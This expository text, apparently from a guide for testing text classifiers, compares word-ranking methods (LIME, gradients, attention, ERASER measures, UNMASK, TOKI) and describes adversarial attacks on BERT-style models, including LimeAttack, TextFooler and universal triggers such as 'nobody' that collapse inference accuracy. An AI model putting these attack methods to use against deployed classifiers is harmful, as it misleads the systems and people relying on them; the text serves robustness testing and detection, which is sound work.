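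LIME has a clearer use when the tester sees only the predicted label. Removing either "balance" or "bank" from the river-bank question leaves the label at `balance`, so deleting single words reveals nothing. Removing both changes the label, and LIME tries such combinations. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack for this situation. The attack makes as many shortened versions of a text as it has words, records the label of each, and fits LIME's linear model to those labels.

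They then replaced LIME with SHAP and with a decision tree. At the smaller query budget, apparently 100 per text, the three success rates differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on both tasks. With 2,000 queries, SHAP and the tree beat LIME by about 2 points. A more complex explanation tool therefore helps little when a tester can make only a few queries.

Zhu and colleagues also tried choosing the words at random. Against BERT, the attack succeeded on 39.3% of film reviews with LIME's ranking and 30.1% with random words. On a second set of reviews, the rates were 36.5% and 32.1%. So the ranking helped, but most of the attack's success came from the search for replacements. When the attacker could see probabilities, the attack succeeded almost equally often with deletion scores and LIME, and deletion scores required slightly fewer changes.

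For chatbot questions, this favours starting with deletion scores when the classifier returns probabilities. The case for LIME is stronger when the texts are long or the classifier returns only a label.

### Checking a ranking against an attacker's changes

A comparison of attacks measures both how well each one ranks words and how well it replaces them. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, tested the ranking separately by starting with texts that an attack had already altered. They knew which words had changed, so they could check whether each method ranked those words highly.

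They scored the rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each changed word adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ to a method's total, where $i$ is the word's position in the ranking, and dividing by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. If an attack changed two words, a method that ranks them first and third scores (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63) = 0.92, and one that ranks them fifth and tenth scores 0.41.

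The study tested 18 combinations of three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers. Gradients gave the best rankings. On Yelp reviews where an attack had changed one to six words, more than 80% of the changed words were in the gradient method's top 20. For the most heavily altered reviews, the attention method's top 20 contained less than 40% of the changed words.

Tuck and Verma used the rankings to detect altered texts. Their program masks the 20 highest-ranked words one at a time, measures how much the classifier's internal representation of the text changes, and passes the results to a small network that predicts whether the text was altered. The table shows the program's average accuracy over the 18 combinations, where guessing would score 50%.

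| Ranking | Average detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradients | 88.5% |
| Gradients combined with attention | 84.6% |
| Attention across layers | 79.1% |
| Random words | 77.5% |

Attention was barely better than random choice. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which attention poorly predicted the effect of removing a word. It is also consistent with MASKER, where attention did better than a poor frequency measure but wasn't compared with gradients.

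A better ranking did not always make a better detector. The correlation between NDCG, which measures ranking quality, and detection accuracy was 0.90 on AG News and 0.72 on Yelp, but 0.26 on film reviews. By attack, it was 0.66 and 0.52 for the two that replace whole words, and −0.10 for the one that misspells them.

The changed words are also an imperfect standard for judging selection methods. TextFooler, one of the three attacks, picks its words by deletion score, which gives an advantage to methods that produce similar scores. The gradient method adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a word, which could give misspelt words higher scores because they often split into several tokens. It also uses only the size of each gradient, so a high score doesn't show which label the word supports. A tester who wants keywords for one label would need a signed method such as integrated gradients.

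### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER, a benchmark for explanations that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2019, provides two standard measures of whether chosen words account for a prediction. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for text $x$, and let $r$ be the chosen words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone}).$$

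High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depends on the words. The sufficiency measure runs the other way, and a value near zero means that the words are enough by themselves. The invented figures for the river-bank question give these results:

| Chosen words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "balance" | 0.94 − 0.85 = 0.09 | 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04 |
| "bank" | 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04 | 0.94 − 0.85 = 0.09 |
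| Both | 0.94 − 0.05 = 0.89 | 0.94 − 0.94 = 0.00 |

For a single word, comprehensiveness is the deletion score, so it has the same weakness with overlapping words. A tester choosing words for new texts should give more weight to sufficiency, which shows that "balance" alone is nearly enough to produce the label.

ERASER averages each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of a text's tokens. In a nine-word question, the first three shares are less than one word, so it makes more sense to test the top one, two and three words.

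Both measures need a comparison with other words, because removing almost anything from a short question can damage it. An eight-word question has only 28 pairs of words, so the tester can remove each pair in turn and see whether removing the keyword pair causes one of the largest falls. It is also better to compute the measures on the test input than on the training question that supplied the keywords, since a word can matter in one sentence and not in another.

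Comprehensiveness can favor deletion scores because both measure how far the probability falls when words are removed. To compare selection methods fairly, a tester needs a measure that none of them uses to choose words.

### Matched texts and random words

The most direct way to prove that a keyword caused an error is to compare the test input with a twin that lacks the keyword. The writer makes a twin for each input that differs only in the keyword, has the same correct label, and reads as naturally. For the question about balancing, a twin is "How do I stand on the river bank?" If the classifier assigns `balance` to the original and rejects the twin, the word "balance" caused the error in that sentence.

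With many pairs, the informative ones are those in which the classifier errs on only one text. Suppose a tester has 100 pairs. The classifier errs on both texts in 15 pairs, only on the keyword version in 30, and only on the twin in 5. The keywords then raise the error rate from 20% to 45%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives

$$\frac{(30 - 5)^2}{30 + 5} = 17.9,$$

which is well above the cut-off of 10.83 for a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the 100 pairs use only ten keywords, though, they aren't independent, and the tester should also check that the effect appears for most of the ten.

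An error should count only if the classifier chooses the label that supplied the keyword.

Twins show that a word matters, but they don't show that the selection method works, because any unusual word might have had the same effect. To test the method, the tester needs texts built around random words of equal frequency. In the toy dataset, "balance" occurs in nine utterances, eight of them under one intent. A suitable random word would also occur in about nine, but three under each intent. The frequencies should match because a classifier may be less confident about words that were rare in its training data, whatever their label.

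The same writer should produce both sets from the same instructions, and both should go through the same label check. A third set, written with no required words, is also useful because it shows how often the classifier errs on that writer's questions in general. The 2024 study of chatbot questions had none of these controls.

A tester can use the same design to compare selection methods. Each method supplies the same number of words per label, and one writer turns all the lists into texts without knowing which method chose which words. The tester then compares the error rates. None of the five comparisons described above did this.

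### Testing word patterns for cause with UNMASK

The UNMASK program by Ravuru and Srivastava automates the use of matched texts. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, instead of ranking single words. It writes each pattern as a small test that a program can run, such as whether a sentence contains "no" or "never". For the sentence-pair dataset, it proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty tests left 172. UNMASK then checked which patterns went with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and kept the ten that scored best.

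It tested whether a classifier uses these patterns in two steps:

1. It took texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and checked whether the classifier chose the pattern's label more often than it did for texts without the pattern.
2. GPT-4o edited the pattern out of texts, a second language model checked the edits, and the program measured the fall in the label's probability.

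All ten patterns passed the first step for both BERT and RoBERTa, but one failed the second step for BERT and four failed it for RoBERTa. So errors on texts that contain a keyword are not enough to show that the keyword caused them. The texts from the first step are still useful to a tester because they are natural test inputs with known labels.

How strongly a pattern was linked to a label did not reliably predict its effect. The odds ratio measures this link by dividing the odds of the label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. The pattern with the highest ratio, 10.01, had "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, and it failed for both classifiers. The pattern in which the two sentences shared more than two words had a ratio of only 3.49, yet removing that overlap lowered the label's probability by 15 percentage points.

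That failure may be partly due to a lack of data, since the "always" pattern occurs in only 1% of the sentence pairs with its label. Removing it still lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for negation words, which passed the test. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a classifier ignores a pattern.

In a check of 100 accepted edits, six did not keep the correct label. When a text contained several patterns, the editor removed them together, so the measured fall can overstate the effect of any one pattern.

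Ravuru and Srivastava also compared UNMASK with counting. They used each method's patterns to retrain the last layer of a toxic-comment classifier, then measured its accuracy on the group it classified worst, out of 16 groups defined by a comment's label and the identity it mentioned. This worst-group accuracy was 59.0% before retraining, 68.2% with PMI words that had passed the same statistical filter, and 71.8% with UNMASK's patterns. Under a different retraining method, unfiltered PMI words did better than UNMASK, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

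PMI's top ten words were all insults, which are part of what makes a comment toxic, while six of UNMASK's ten patterns involved words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations. This difference matters for writing test inputs because a tester can easily write a harmless comment that mentions a religion, and its correct label is clear.

### Words that fool a model on almost any text

Research on universal triggers further supports counting. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues introduced these triggers, which are words or short phrases, found using gradients, that push a model towards a wrong answer on many different texts. Their targets included models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word such as "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on pairs where the second sentence did follow.

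The triggers tended to be words with a very high PMI for the wrong label, so a tester with only the training data would have found many of them near the top of a list ranked by PMI. But a list can contain every trigger and still consist mostly of words that don't fool the classifier, and UNMASK's results suggest that such words exist. "Nobody" can also change a sentence's meaning or make it unclear, so the original label isn't always a fair standard for judging the prediction.

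### Do the deciding words have anything to do with the label?

Testers can also check whether the words behind a prediction are related in meaning to the label. Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) automate this check in a program called TOKI, described in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*. Guo and colleagues had also separated genuine class-indicating words from fake ones, but they started from word counts, while TOKI starts from the target classifier's predictions.

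It works as follows:

1. An explanation tool such as LIME scores the words in training texts that the classifier labelled correctly, and TOKI averages each word's scores for each label.
2. TOKI groups the words by the similarity of their word vectors.
3. It marks a group as related if the group's average vector is close enough to that of the label's name. Grouping helps with indirect links. "Extension" is not obviously related to "computer", for example, but it is close to "file", which is.
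4. For a new prediction, it adds up the scores of the related words and those of the unrelated words. If the unrelated total is larger, it marks the prediction as untrustworthy.

The program sets the threshold in step 3 using about 32,000 pairs of synonyms and as many random pairs. It also repeats the process with several kinds of word vector and takes a vote, because any one kind can be biased.

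A tester might add the important words from one text to another because this can expose a weakness that altering the original text misses. In one example, a BERT classifier correctly labelled an Amazon review as negative, but the most important words were "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Replacing the important words with synonyms didn't change the prediction, and neither did an automated attack. But adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review changed its label to negative.

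TOKI's attack replaces related words with similar ones that have a low score for the label, such as "humorous" for "entertaining", and unrelated words with similar ones that have a high score for a different label. It was more effective and changed fewer words than A2T, an existing method that chooses synonyms by meaning alone.

Tung and colleagues tested the trustworthiness check, TOKI, on about 8,000 predictions with labels based on human judgements. Its accuracy was 142% higher than that of a baseline that used only the classifier's confidence. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the baseline must have scored 41% or less, which is weak. The result does support the narrower point that high confidence doesn't indicate that a prediction was made for good reasons.

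The words that TOKI marks as unrelated are convenient for test inputs, as are the fake class-indicating words that Guo and colleagues found. But the check would miss the problem with the river-bank question. "Balance" is clearly related to the intent `balance`, so a prediction based on it would probably pass, even though the word misleads the classifier when it has another sense.
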